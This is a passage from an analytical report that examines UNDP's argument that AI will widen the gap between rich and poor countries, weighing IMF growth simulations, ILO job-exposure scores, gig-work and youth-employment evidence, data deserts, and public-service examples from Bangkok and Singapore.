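That result depends on what AI replaces, and AI has developed differently from the robots in the model. Schellekens's deck shows AI changing knowledge and communication jobs the most and leaving manual jobs largely unaffected. If AI mainly replaces skilled work, the terms of trade should instead improve for many poor countries, because software, legal advice and medical expertise would become cheaper to import while the shirts they export would hold their price. Countries that sell office services abroad, such as India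 and the Philippines, would lose. If factory robots later become cheap and capable, the original result could return.

Barhoumi and colleagues describe a more recent version of the same worry, in which manufacturers may move production back to advanced economies as robots cut labour costs, and investors may favour places with reliable electricity, clear rules and good access to data. These scenarios come from group discussions rather than a model, and their timing would depend on how fast robots become cheaper. The participants also thought stronger political resistance to AI could slow rich countries down, because more of their workers have jobs it could affect.

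### The IMF's simulations of the world economy

*The Global Impact of AI* is the most detailed attempt to compare countries. Cerutti and colleagues start from a TFP gain in a benchmark country and rescale it for each region *i*:

gain in *i* = benchmark gain × access in *i* × (preparedness in *i* × exposure in *i*) / (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure)

Exposure is the share of workers in the occupations that overlap most with AI's abilities. Preparedness is the score on the IMF's index. Access equals 1 unless a region has trouble getting chips, data or models. Cerutti and colleagues use a low and a high version of the gain, which are 1.5% and 4.3% over ten years for the United States. They then feed the gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, which adds the effects of investment, trade, interest rates and exchange rates.

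| Region | GDP after ten years, high case | Low case | High case, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.4% | +1.8% | 0.53 |
| Other advanced economies | +4.7% | +1.6% | 0.46 |
| EU and Switzerland | +4.4% | +1.5% | 0.43 |
| China | +3.5% | +1.2% | 0.34 |
| Emerging economies: Latin America, Middle East, Africa | +3.2% | +1.1% | 0.32 |
| Emerging economies: Asia, Russia and others | +3.0% | +1.0% | 0.30 |
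| Low-income countries | +2.7% | +0.9% | 0.27 |
| Rest of the world | +2.2% | +0.7% | 0.22 |

World GDP rises by nearly 4% in the high case and 1.3% in the low one, relative to a world without AI.

The United States gains twice as much as low-income countries, which fits UNDP's argument, but the effect on the income gap would be small. If an American earned 20 times as much as someone in a low-income country, and nothing else changed, the ratio would rise to about 20.5 after ten years. The difference in annual growth is 0.26 percentage points, less than half of the growth lead that low-income countries had in the 2010s. If that lead returned, poor countries would still catch up, but more slowly. If they are no longer catching up, as the World Bank's recent figures suggest for many of them, even this small difference would mean divergence.

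It is also important to see how much of the result is an assumption. The rich countries' larger productivity gain does not emerge from the simulation, because Cerutti and colleagues put it in at the start by multiplying exposure by preparedness. In construction and most services, which make up over half of the economy in both places, the formula gives low-income countries about a third of the American gain:

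(0.47 × 0.35) / (0.67 × 0.77) ≈ 0.32

The fraction is below 0.4 in the other two sectors as well. Yet GDP in low-income countries rises half as much as in the United States, so trade and investment apparently pass on some of the rich countries' gain. Anyone who rejects the formula has little reason to accept the rest. The preparedness index partly measures income, and exposure counts jobs like those in offices, so a farming country gets a low score even if free advice by phone would help its farmers a lot. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that China's score may also be too low, because AI could improve factory robots more than its effect on factory workers' jobs suggests.

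The estimate for the poorest countries is the least reliable. Cerutti and colleagues' low-income group contains eight countries, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Cambodia. They place Afghanistan and Malawi in the "rest of the world", which they assume has the same AI exposure and preparedness as the low-income group.

Two further scenarios build on the high case. In the first, export restrictions halve the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. Their GDP gains fall by about 1 percentage point on average, and the United States gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. Emerging economies lose the most because they were better placed to use the restricted exports.

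In the second scenario, each emerging and low-income region becomes as well prepared as the best country in its group. For low-income countries, preparedness rises from 0.38 (a slightly higher starting value than in the main calculation) to 0.48. By the formula, this would make their productivity gain about a quarter larger. If GDP followed in proportion, their GDP gain would rise from 2.7% to about 3.4%, still well below the American 5.4%. With these assumptions, better preparation can't close the gap, because it doesn't change what kinds of work people do.

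In the simulations, capital on balance flows slightly from rich countries to poor ones, which also contradicts Alonso and colleagues. In services that aren't traded internationally, such as schools and hospitals, AI raises productivity more in rich countries than in poor ones. These services become cheaper in rich countries, and the dollar and other rich countries' currencies lose some of their real value. That helps rich countries export more, which outweighs the extra investment they attract, so their current accounts improve and they lend more to the rest of the world or borrow less from it. Two IMF papers with reasonable assumptions reach opposite conclusions about the direction of capital, so UNDP would be unwise to count capital flight as an established cause of divergence.

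### A temporary gap or a lasting one

Both papers leave open how long countries would take to catch up with the early adopters. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) model small open economies, where advanced countries that are prepared for AI adopt it earlier and grow faster straight away. They find that the resulting divergence is temporary but could last a long time.

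Even a temporary gap can cost a poor country a lot of income. Suppose AI raises income by 10%, and the gain reaches a rich country in 2030 and a poor one in 2045. By 2045 the ratio between their incomes is back where it started, but the poor country has missed an extra 10% a year for 15 years, which adds up to one and a half years' income. If AI keeps improving, a new gap may open before the old one has closed.

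The gap is more likely to last if AI mostly helps people who are already skilled, because that would favour countries that are already ahead. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, are particularly concerned about countries below a certain threshold of human capital, meaning the education and skills that let people learn and adapt. They recommend watching whether AI mainly augments skilled workers and capable firms or makes it cheaper for everyone to adopt technology. Cheaper adoption could help poor countries take up older technologies too, such as better accounting or irrigation, which is where Yusuf thinks most of these countries' potential lies.

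### Profits, taxes and interest rates

All the figures so far are for production, but people in a poor country may not receive everything that AI adds there. Cerutti and colleagues' model has no foreign ownership and treats AI as a rise in productivity rather than a service that a country has to buy, so it probably makes the outcome for poor countries look better than it would be.

Suppose AI lets firms in a poor country produce $3 billion more a year, and they pay $1 billion of that to AI companies in California. The payment counts as an import, so GDP rises by only $2 billion. If foreign-owned companies inside the country earn another $500 million of the gain as profit, that profit counts toward GDP but not national income, which rises by $1.5 billion because half of the gain has gone abroad. National income is arguably the better measure for UNDP's question, partly because the Human Development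 Index uses it.

How much of AI's profits leave a country depends on competition among AI companies. Barhoumi and colleagues expect a "winner-take-most" pattern, with profits going disproportionately to AI-intensive firms and countries, because few companies can make the huge investments that frontier models need. Yusuf points out that when the background paper appeared in 2025, the leading AI companies were not earning enough to cover the cost of building and training their models. Free, open models could also keep companies from charging much for AI.

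Tax revenue also depends on the price of AI. Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages, and Barhoumi and colleagues expect that revenue to shrink as AI takes over work. They expect the worst problems in countries that mainly consume AI services. The United States can at least tax the companies that profit from AI.

But tax revenue doesn't always fall. Suppose a clerk earns $3,000 and pays 10% in tax, or $300. The employer replaces the clerk with AI that costs $1,000, makes $2,000 more profit and pays 20% tax on it. The government now collects $400 instead of $300, although it may also have to support the unemployed clerk. If the AI costs $2,800, the extra profit is only $200 and the government collects $40. The other $2,800 goes to a foreign company that the government may be unable to tax. Raising taxes on profits would recover only part of the loss, since companies can move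 and other countries compete for them.

AI could also raise poor countries' borrowing costs before it raises productivity anywhere, because real interest rates may rise in advance if investors come to expect very fast growth. That would hurt governments with large debts. A government that owes 60% of GDP would eventually pay an extra 1.2% of GDP every year if its real interest rate rose by 2 points. By comparison, in the IMF's low case, AI adds only 0.9% to a low-income country's GDP after ten years. According to Barhoumi and colleagues, real interest rates so far give little sign that markets expect very fast growth.

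## The vulnerability gap: jobs at risk and protection for workers

How much AI hurts a country's workers depends on how many lose their jobs and how much each loses as a result. UNDP's vulnerability gap covers both, because it includes the means of absorbing a job loss, such as unemployment benefits, retraining and other decent jobs to move to.

Poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs exposed to AI, though UNDP thinks they are more vulnerable overall. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of existing jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. If employers everywhere cut the same fraction of these jobs, poorer countries would suffer more only if each laid-off worker there lost over three times as much, relative to average pay, as one in a high-income country.

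That could happen. Suppose one in ten of the automatable jobs disappears in each kind of country. In the rich country, a worker takes six months to find a similar job and receives benefits worth 60% of the old wage in the meantime, losing 20% of a year's pay. In the poor country, a worker gets no benefits and spends two years in casual work at half the old wage, losing a full year's pay. If all jobs pay the average wage, the rich country's workers lose 0.28% of a year's wages and the poor country's lose 0.45%. But if the worker in the poor country recovers after one year instead of two, the loss there falls to 0.23%, less than in the rich country. UNDP's claim therefore depends on what happens to people after they lose a job, and evidence on that is much scarcer than evidence on exposure.

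### How researchers score exposure

The main international scores come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, and NASK, a Polish research institute. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI and Jobs* that they started from Poland's official list of nearly 30,000 work tasks because it is about ten times as detailed as the international list. They asked 1,640 people employed in Poland how far AI could automate tasks from their own line of work. A smaller group of experts then reviewed the resulting ratings, which covered 2,861 tasks. The researchers used these ratings to build an AI model that scored the tasks on the international list, so they could estimate exposure in any country with data on occupations.

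An occupation's category depends on the average score of its tasks and how much the scores vary. The top category, "Gradient 4", contains occupations with a high average and little variation. If every task of a data-entry clerk scores 0.7 out of 1, for example, an employer might manage without the clerk. An event organizer might have tasks that score 0.9, such as writing invitations, and just as many that score 0.1, such as calming down a caterer. The average is 0.5, but a person still has to do the low-scoring tasks.

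There is some evidence that this distinction matters. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, cite American research that found demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose, but increased when exposure varied more between tasks.

A job with a high score won't necessarily disappear, because the score reflects what people think the technology can do and leaves out whether employers will pay for it or customers will accept it. The scores are also from May 2025, so they probably understate what today's AI agents can do.

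### Women's jobs and men's jobs

UNDP's main exposure figure is that 4.7% of women's employment is highly exposed to automation, compared with 2.4% of men's. In the January article, Schellekens attributes the numbers to "a recent sample", but they are Gmyrek and colleagues' global estimates of Gradient 4 employment. The ILO applied the scores to labour force surveys from more than 140 countries, according to a summary on the eTrade for all website. Overall, 3.3% of the world's jobs are in Gradient 4, and about a quarter have at least some exposure.

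Women are more exposed mainly because they hold so many clerical jobs. A 2026 ILO brief gives much higher figures, with 16% of female-dominated roles in the most exposed categories, compared with 3% of male-dominated ones. These seem to be shares of occupations, not workers, so an occupation with a thousand people would count as much as one with a million.

In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's are in Gradient 4. The women's share is about twice the worldwide figure for women, and the gap between the sexes is also wider than it is worldwide. The exposure figures therefore don't show that poorer countries are more vulnerable. The Philippines is an exception among poorer countries, with more than 40% of women's employment having some exposure, a level the ILO also finds in Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

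### Why the objection is stronger than it looks

Three other estimates, which count all jobs with some exposure to AI, show the same pattern as the World Bank's comparison of rich and poor countries.

| Estimate | High-income countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Some exposure, 2025 index by Gmyrek and colleagues | 34% | 11% (low-income) |
| Some exposure, 2026 study by Gmyrek and colleagues | 32% | 15% (low-income) |
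| Some exposure, 2026 brief by the ILO | 41% | 11% (low-income) |
| Open to automation, World Bank | 14.2% | 4.5% (low- and middle-income) |

The World Bank must be using a broader category than the ILO's Gradient 4, because even the Bank's figure for poorer countries is above the world average of 3.3% for Gradient 4.

These estimates probably overstate exposure in poor countries because they assume that people in the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere. In 2026, Gmyrek and colleagues checked this with skills surveys from 46 countries. They found that workers in developing countries do much less non-routine analysis, the kind of work generative AI affects most, even in occupations with high exposure scores. For example, an office manager in Vientiane may spend less of the week on spreadsheets and reports than one in Oslo.

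The effect on hiring has also been smaller so far. The World Bank reports an analysis of online job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025, which found that advertisements for jobs AI can easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release. Elsewhere the fall was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, employers in poor countries fill many jobs without advertising online, so the data could miss some of the decline in hiring.

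A further problem for UNDP's argument is that exposure can also bring benefits. In the IMF's growth simulations, countries with more exposed jobs get larger productivity gains. If low exposure is a reason for poor countries to gain little from AI, it should also be a reason for them to lose few jobs to it. To argue that they gain less and lose more, UNDP needs to explain why low exposure would limit their gains more than their losses.

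### Disruption before benefits

In poor countries, the people whose jobs AI could automate mostly work in offices and are already online, so employers can replace them fairly quickly, but many of the people AI could help are offline. Gmyrek and colleagues call this "small buffer, big bottlenecks". They first found it in Latin America and the Caribbean, where nearly half of the jobs that could benefit from AI lacked the basic digital technology to do so. They have since found the same pattern worldwide and conclude that disruption may reach developing countries sooner than the productivity gains.

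The World Bank estimates that AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and complement another 16.2%, or 3.6 jobs helped for each one threatened. If 90% of the first group and half of the second had a good enough internet connection, AI would threaten about 4% of jobs and help about 8%. (The 90% is an assumption for illustration, and the half is a figure for Latin America.) The ratio would fall from 3.6 to 2, then rise again as more people came online.

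This is a good reason to expect a difficult period, but not on its own a reason to expect lasting harm.

### What employers expect

Employers' own plans might be a better guide to job losses than exposure scores. Schellekens's summary page on UNDP's website says that 75% of surveyed firms expect job losses alongside new roles, while UNDP's description of an infographic on the same page refers to "1 in 4 firms facing AI-driven job losses". The page doesn't name a survey that would show which figure is right.

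The most likely source is the World Economic Forum's 2023 survey of employers, in which about 75% of companies expected to adopt AI, half of all companies expected it to create jobs and a quarter expected it to eliminate them. If UNDP used this survey, the infographic is right and the text wrongly presents the share of firms expecting to adopt AI as the share expecting job losses. The World Bank also reports that firms expect AI to have a positive effect on employment, which is hard to reconcile with 75% of firms expecting job losses.

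### Informal work and safety nets

In response to the exposure figures, UNDP also argues that workers in poor countries have less protection. Informal jobs, which usually come without unemployment insurance, health benefits or a pension, made up 88% of employment in India in 2024 and 59.4% in Indonesia in early 2025. Both figures appear in UNDP's background paper *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*, by Natarajan, Barua and colleagues at the Aapti Institute. Across Asia and the Pacific, the share was 68% in 2018, according to *The Evolving Future of Work in the Asian Region* (Zainudeen, 2025).

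But the 88% doesn't show that AI threatens most Indian workers. According to the World Bank, nearly nine in ten people in low- and lower-middle-income countries work in businesses with fewer than ten workers, and most of these businesses are in farming, retail and hospitality. AI is unlikely to replace a vegetable seller in Patna soon. Informality matters more for a bank clerk who loses a formal job, because most other jobs are informal.

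Natarajan and colleagues expect some displaced workers to move into informal work. In an endnote, however, they acknowledge that there is little research on this, and that a study of Brazil and the history of earlier automation suggest the effect is minimal. This matters because falling into informal work is the main way losing a job could harm a worker far more in India than in Germany.

Schellekens's slide deck names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries without the budgets to cushion job losses, but gives no figures for those budgets. A country with few exposed jobs also has fewer people to support. In the invented example above, 0.45% of the poor country's workers lose their jobs. Paying each of them 60% of the average wage for six months would cost about 0.14% of the country's annual wages, which many governments could probably afford. Administering the payments is harder, because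 if most work is unregistered, officials can't easily tell who has lost a job or who has found another.

Some Asian governments are extending protection to gig workers, who find jobs through apps and websites. UNDP's *The gig economy is reshaping work in Asia and the Pacific* (2026) praises Malaysia's 2025 Gig Workers Bill, which covers dispute resolution and social security, and Singapore's compulsory pension contributions for ride-hailing and delivery workers. But UNDP says AI threatens gig workers who work online more than those who provide services in person. Singapore's rule helps drivers and couriers but leaves out the translators and copywriters whom AI is more likely to replace. Similarly, according to Natarajan and colleagues, India is cautiously extending social protection to offline gig workers while hardly considering online ones.

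### Call centres and the route out of poverty

The most serious reply is that AI could keep poor countries from gaining new jobs. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology accounted for only 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of economic growth, according to the World Bank. These sectors would look minor in a count of exposed jobs. If AI stopped them from growing, Kenya could lose much more income than one would expect from the number of layoffs.

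Gmyrek and colleagues call this danger a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialization, in which countries lose factory jobs before they become rich. Clerical work gave many people in today's rich countries their first good job, and it helped women in particular enter the workforce. A poor country could miss this stage without any layoffs if the offices never open.

Exporting office services is especially risky because foreign customers decide whether to automate the work. A bank in Chicago can replace a call centre in Manila with software even if nobody in Manila uses AI. Slow local adoption of AI therefore protects jobs that serve local customers much better than jobs that serve foreign ones.

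The evidence on how AI affects outsourcing is mixed. The World Bank cites a large freelance platform on which jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. It also cites studies suggesting that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others that find no measurable effect. Higher productivity could reduce or increase outsourcing. If AI lets a call-center agent handle 100 calls a day instead of 50, a client with 1,000 calls a day needs 10 agents instead of 20. But each call becomes cheaper, and if the client responds by outsourcing 2,000 calls a day, all 20 agents keep their jobs.

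The Philippines fits UNDP's description best because it has a large outsourcing industry and high exposure among women. But high exposure does not necessarily mean lost jobs, and the platform's 39% fall covers freelance work across many countries, not Philippine call centres. In December 2025, Zainudeen still listed AI's effect on the outsourcing industry as an open research question.

The evidence of harm is better for **India**. After generative AI arrived, employers posted fewer white-collar jobs in the occupations that AI can most easily replace, and postings for entry-level jobs fell most. Across South Asia, the World Bank estimates that postings fell by about 20% in the occupations that are most exposed to AI and that it can readily replace.

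The Bank also reports that South Asian job postings fell by 1.6% after ChatGPT's release, in data on some 196,000 firms. According to the notes to its chart, this is the decline at relatively exposed firms compared with relatively unexposed ones, not a fall in all hiring. The effect was larger at foreign multinationals' local offices than at South Asian firms without foreign customers. That supports UNDP's worry about exports, because multinationals can most easily move or automate work across borders. The data end in early 2025, before AI agents became as capable as they are now.

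Viet Nam is a less convincing example. It is the fourth-largest developing-country exporter of the goods used to build AI systems, behind China, Mexico and Malaysia, so the AI boom is already bringing it business. The main danger is probably that cheaper, more capable robots will make low wages less of an advantage in manufacturing. The exposure scores don't cover this risk because Gmyrek and colleagues deliberately limited them to generative AI, excluding other kinds used in factories. If such robots arrive soon, Viet Nam could be far more vulnerable than its score implies.

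### Online gig work in India and Indonesia

Online freelancers should be among the first to feel AI's effects, since clients can hire and drop them within days. Natarajan and colleagues studied them using the Online Labour Index, a dataset from the ILO and Oxford University that tracks the main freelance websites. India's market is mature and its number of registered workers has levelled off, while Indonesia's has grown quickly from a small base. Indian freelancers mostly do software and technology work, while Indonesians do more creative and multimedia work.

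The researchers divided jobs into those where AI already produced good results and those where it didn't, then compared how postings in each group changed after the release of generative AI tools, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if postings fell from 100 to 80 in the first group and from 100 to 95 in the second, the estimated effect would be a loss of 15 postings, because 5 of the 20 lost in the first group would presumably have gone anyway.

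Natarajan and colleagues estimated a negative effect, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.265). If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this large about a quarter of the time.

Most of the findings come from interviews instead. The team spoke to a handful of freelancers, chosen in groups of three from jobs that AI already did well and jobs that it didn't, and to 12 experts, including clients and researchers. Some freelancers reported shrinking demand for simple tasks, and experts and employers saw demand shrink for repetitive work with clear instructions. Workers on complicated projects found AI useful for research, drafts and proposals. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that AI tends to replace people on simple tasks it does well, such as routine copywriting, and to help them with work that needs more context, such as product design.

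Indonesian freelancers said clients now expected faster delivery because of AI, whereas Indian freelancers reported no such pressure. One Indonesian could earn $200 to $300 from a domestic client and $600 to $900 from a foreign one for similar work. At those rates, someone who lost foreign clients to AI and replaced them with local ones could lose about two-thirds of their income without becoming unemployed.

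The sample was tiny, and everyone in it was between 20 and 30 and comfortable with digital tools. It included only people still doing gig work, so it missed anyone AI had already driven out, which would make the findings too optimistic. On the other hand, UNDP later quoted the researchers as concluding that generative AI "tends to replace low-complexity, low-wage tasks" and makes it harder for beginners to enter the market, which is a firmer conclusion than their statistics support.

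Larger studies support the general pattern. Gmyrek and colleagues cite one in which postings for writing, coding and similar tasks fell by 21% relative to more manual work, and another in which demand for freelance writers and translators collapsed. The Aapti study is best read as a description of how freelancers in two countries experience the effect, while the evidence for the effect comes from other studies.

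### Young workers

In the January article, Schellekens writes that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5% in recent years, but doesn't mention that the data are American. In the slide deck, Schellekens does mention this and advises caution, but adds that the patterns "hold more widely". The source is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). Its November 2025 version put the decline at 16% relative to less exposed workers, after adjusting for changes at each firm. The 5% is presumably the fall in the number of jobs, with no comparison group.

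The August 2026 revision of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, this shortfall was 15%. Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% figure does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs.

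Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than firing more, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress in their summary of the update that they can't say how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show smaller gaps than ADP's records. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms, so two of the most popular alternative explanations look weak. AI probably explains a fair part of the gap.

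Results from other countries vary. SIEPR, another Stanford institute, reports similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in Britain. The World Bank reports that generative AI reduced job postings in China, most sharply for entry-level and highly educated workers. The Indian data show a similar pattern for entry-level office jobs. But the World Bank's comparison of 84 economies finds no clear effect outside high-income countries as a group.

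These results are consistent if, in developing countries, the American pattern holds only for graduates looking for their first office job, especially at large or internationally connected firms. It probably doesn't hold for young people in general, most of whom work in jobs that generative AI barely affects.

But that narrow group can matter a lot. Some countries in the Middle East and North Africa have youth unemployment above 25%, concentrated among educated people. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as regional hubs for exporting services, and the World Bank thinks losing jobs to AI could have substantial consequences there. A graduate in Amman who can't get a first office job may have no good alternative, while one in Chicago can more easily move into a less exposed occupation that is still hiring.

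## Missing data, public services and environmental costs

Many of AI's possible harms and benefits don't show up in wages. For example, an AI system may reject a loan application, a city may use AI to repair streetlights sooner, and a data centre may use up a town's water. These effects widen inequality between countries only if poorer countries get more of the harm or less of the benefit. UNDP's Human Development Index would also leave out many of them. For instance, a country's people could lose most of their privacy without its score falling.

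### Data deserts

Tucker and Clement, in UNDP's book of background papers, are concerned about "data deserts", meaning groups or places with few digital records. To build an AI system that assesses people, engineers train it on many people's records. The system then uses one person's records to make a prediction about that person. Ordinary bias usually enters during training. For example, if a bank rarely lent to women in the past, a system trained on its decisions may underrate women.

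A data desert can also cause trouble in the second step, because the person's own records are missing. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, compares this to a GPS device in a tunnel, which can't locate the car even if its map is perfect. In what Tucker calls "algorithmic exclusion", the system may make no prediction for the person, or it may guess the missing data and make a less accurate prediction.

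A standard fairness check can miss people who get no prediction. Suppose 1,000 urban and 1,000 rural people apply for loans. The system finds enough records to assess 950 of the urban applicants and 500 of the rural ones, and approves 70% of those it assesses in each group. An auditor who compares these approval rates will find no bias, yet 665 urban applicants get loans and only 350 rural ones do. MIT Sloan, drawing on Tucker's work, advises companies to count the people who get no prediction and treat each missing prediction as a failure.

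Missing records create inequality between countries as well as within them, because the same software fails more people where fewer have records. One of Tucker's examples is a credit system that needs five years of formal income history. It could assess most workers in a country where nearly all jobs are formal, but few in India, where 88% of jobs are informal. Whole countries can also lack data. Hu and Fang note in their background paper on climate that many of the least developed countries and small island states lack weather stations, so AI forecasts there may have to rely on coarser regional data.

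The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect. Tucker calls the problem widespread in *Algorithmic exclusion*, but Tucker and Clement don't estimate how many more people it affects in poor countries than in rich ones.

Tucker and Clement's medical example is AI devices that photograph a patient's eye and detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, within 60 seconds. The patient needs no earlier records, so the second step works for everyone. One device's developers trained it on British and American data and another's used Singaporean data, but Tucker and Clement go too far in concluding that predictions for other large populations "will be inaccurate". The study they cite on the Singaporean device used images from "multiethnic populations", and a clinic in Cambodia could test how well the device works on its own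 patients. A bigger obstacle may be that more than half of diabetes cases in South-East Asia are undiagnosed, so many people who need the test don't know to ask for it.

AI can also shrink data deserts. A lender can use online purchases, or satellite images of a small farm's crops, to assess somebody who has no credit history. Schellekens reports that AI credit scoring in Mongolia has led to more than $70 million in "micro-loans" to nearly 4,000 businesses. The average of about $17,500 per business suggests that most of the money went to established small firms rather than to the street traders whom banks find hardest to assess.

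### Digital identity

A national ID number can serve as a "key" that links a person's records. If a farmer's tax file, phone payments and school certificates all carry the same number, a lender can combine them easily. The United States and Britain have no such universal number, so data brokers match names, addresses and phone numbers instead. This matching works worst for poor people, who move and change phones more often, and for minorities, whose names clerks are more likely to misspell.

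Twelve of the 13 Asia-Pacific countries in Tucker and Clement's table have mandatory national IDs. India's Aadhaar system, which isn't in the table, had enrolled more than 1.3 billion people by 2024. Several poorer countries are therefore ahead of some of the richest in national IDs, one of the foundations of AI services, and this counts slightly against UNDP's thesis.

However, once agencies require an ID, anyone without a working one may be worse off than before. In its early years, India's Aadhaar system sometimes failed to verify people's biometrics, and some of them received their benefits late or not at all. A failure rate of just 1% among those enrolled would affect 13 million people. In Myanmar, long-standing communities in Rakhine State have trouble getting identity papers. Some indigenous groups in the Philippines had a similar problem, so the government organized registration in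 remote areas.

Richer countries exclude people too. In Japan, people have to visit an office to renew their digital ID card, which is difficult for some disabled people. The difference between countries is probably how quickly their governments notice and fix such problems.

Tucker and Clement acknowledge that some groups may want to limit their visibility in data. A file that links someone's ID to their medical history, voter registration and purchases is useful to a lender, but also to a hacker or a secret police force. Persecuted minorities can be safest where little data about them exists, so collecting more data does not always reduce exclusion.

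### Languages

Papua New Guinea has more than 800 languages and Indonesia more than 700. Tucker and Clement expect AI to work better for people who know the national language, because developers have more text in it to train on. Most of this inequality is within countries, for example between an official in Jakarta and a villager who speaks only a local language. Language also affects the gap between countries when a national language has few speakers. Laos is at a disadvantage compared with the Philippines, where many people can use AI in English.

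AI can also make up for some of the disadvantage. In their governance paper for UNDP, Aneja, Gupta and John describe Jugalbandi, an Indian chatbot that Microsoft developed with two partners. Someone can speak or write to it in a local language to ask about a scholarship. The chatbot searches government databases, which are mostly in English, and answers in the person's language, so the government doesn't have to translate its databases into every language.

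But the chatbot has to understand the question, find the right document and translate the answer, and errors accumulate across these steps. Suppose it gets each step right 98% of the time for a Hindi speaker and 90% of the time for a speaker of a much smaller language. If the errors are independent, the Hindi speaker gets a good answer 94% of the time and the other speaker 73% of the time. Aneja and colleagues add that wrong answers do more damage where people have no other source to check them against.

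### Traffy Fondue in Bangkok

UNDP's publicity relies heavily on two examples of better public services. In Bangkok, people use Traffy Fondue to report potholes, rubbish and broken streetlights. According to Thai PBS World's *Traffy Fondue*, users add the service as a contact in the messaging app LINE, describe the problem, attach a photo and give the location. NSTDA, the Thai science agency whose engineers built the platform, says AI then classifies the report and sends it to the responsible agency.

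The "nearly 600,000" reports in UNDP's publicity are complaints from Traffy Fondue's first two years. According to the platform's website, the city received 588,842 and resolved about 79% of them. Roads accounted for 201,355, or about a third, although Aneja and colleagues write that most complaints concerned roads. The platform started in mid-2022, not in 2024 as they write, and the city has since received more than 865,000 complaints and resolved over 700,000, according to The Nation's *BMA launches English version of Traffy Fondue for international users*.

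The best evidence that Traffy Fondue helped is a comparison with the city's older 1555 call centre. Akkawattanakul and Matsuyuki (2025), in *Impact of Information Technology on Urban Management Efficiency*, found that Traffy Fondue handled 2.61 times as many complaints and that the city resolved them much faster. NSTDA has also published nationwide figures.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
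| Time to resolve a complaint in Bangkok (Akkawattanakul and Matsuyuki) | 7 days, call centre | 1–2 days, Traffy Fondue |
| Time to resolve a complaint, national (NSTDA) | 90 days in 2023 | 15 days in 2026 |
| Time to acknowledge a complaint, national (NSTDA) | 12 days in 2023 | 1 day in 2026 |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of AI. People may report easier problems through the app than by phone, and Akkawattanakul and Matsuyuki found that the city had simplified its procedures and changed how it allocated money for repairs.

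AI sorts complaints at the start, so it should mainly shorten the wait before an agency acknowledges them. In NSTDA's figures, that wait fell by 11 days, while the total time fell by 75. Even if AI caused all of the faster acknowledgement, it would explain only roughly 15% of the time saved. The rest presumably came from agencies finishing repairs sooner, though the number of participating organizations also grew eighteen-fold over those three years, and a change in which agencies take part could have shifted the average.

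Agencies nationwide took 90 days on average in 2023 to resolve complaints on the same platform that Bangkok used to resolve them in a day or two. The researchers and NSTDA may have measured time differently, but such a large gap also suggests that the organization behind the software matters more than the software. Agencies had resolved over 733,000 of the more than 940,000 complaints received before the developers upgraded the platform's AI, according to Pattaya Mail's *Upgraded AI technology in ‘Traffy Fondue’ to accurately understand issues*.

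### Moments of Life in Singapore

UNDP's other example is weaker evidence for AI. Singapore launched Moments of Life in 2018 and later renamed it LifeSG. In a single application, new parents can register a birth, apply for a cash gift and open a savings account for the child. UNDP says in its press release that this cut the paperwork from about 120 minutes to 15.

The Singaporean government claims a smaller saving, with its LifeSG website giving the earlier time as 60 minutes, half of UNDP's figure. Like UNDP, Liang, Sheng and colleagues write in their paper on public services in UNDP's book that parents used to spend two hours on the paperwork, but they put the reduction at 70%. That is closer to the 75% cut from the government's 60 minutes to 15 than to the 87.5% cut from their own 120 minutes to 15.

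The government also doesn't attribute the saving to AI. A factsheet from its technology agency, GovTech (2022), explains that parents used to deal with three agencies, and Smart Nation and Digital Government Group's *Moments of Life* (2019) describes the service as "integrating and bundling services across Government agencies". This is ordinary digitization that a government could do without AI.

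That is fairly good news for poorer countries. If most of the gain comes from combining several forms into one, or from sending a repair crew promptly, a government can get it without the best models or much computing power. It still needs agencies that share records and a budget for road repairs, which are hard to arrange, as they were before AI.

### Pilots and failures

The two governance papers are more cautious than UNDP's publicity. Aneja and colleagues write that evidence on AI's consequences in the public sector "remains limited", and some of their examples are plans rather than results. In the slide deck, Schellekens lists among AI's benefits "digital listening" tools that let remote communities shape local planning by voice or text. Aneja and colleagues' example of such a tool is an Indonesian one that, according to an endnote, nobody had used in a real setting as of September 2023.

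Liang and colleagues warn about "digital ornaments", systems that look modern but do little. In 2017, Chinese inspectors found that the search function failed on 20% of government service platforms. One province later added AI to its service centres but left the administrative procedures behind them largely unchanged. Such systems can even add to the work of frontline staff, who have to enter the same data twice or keep sending photos to prove they have done their work.

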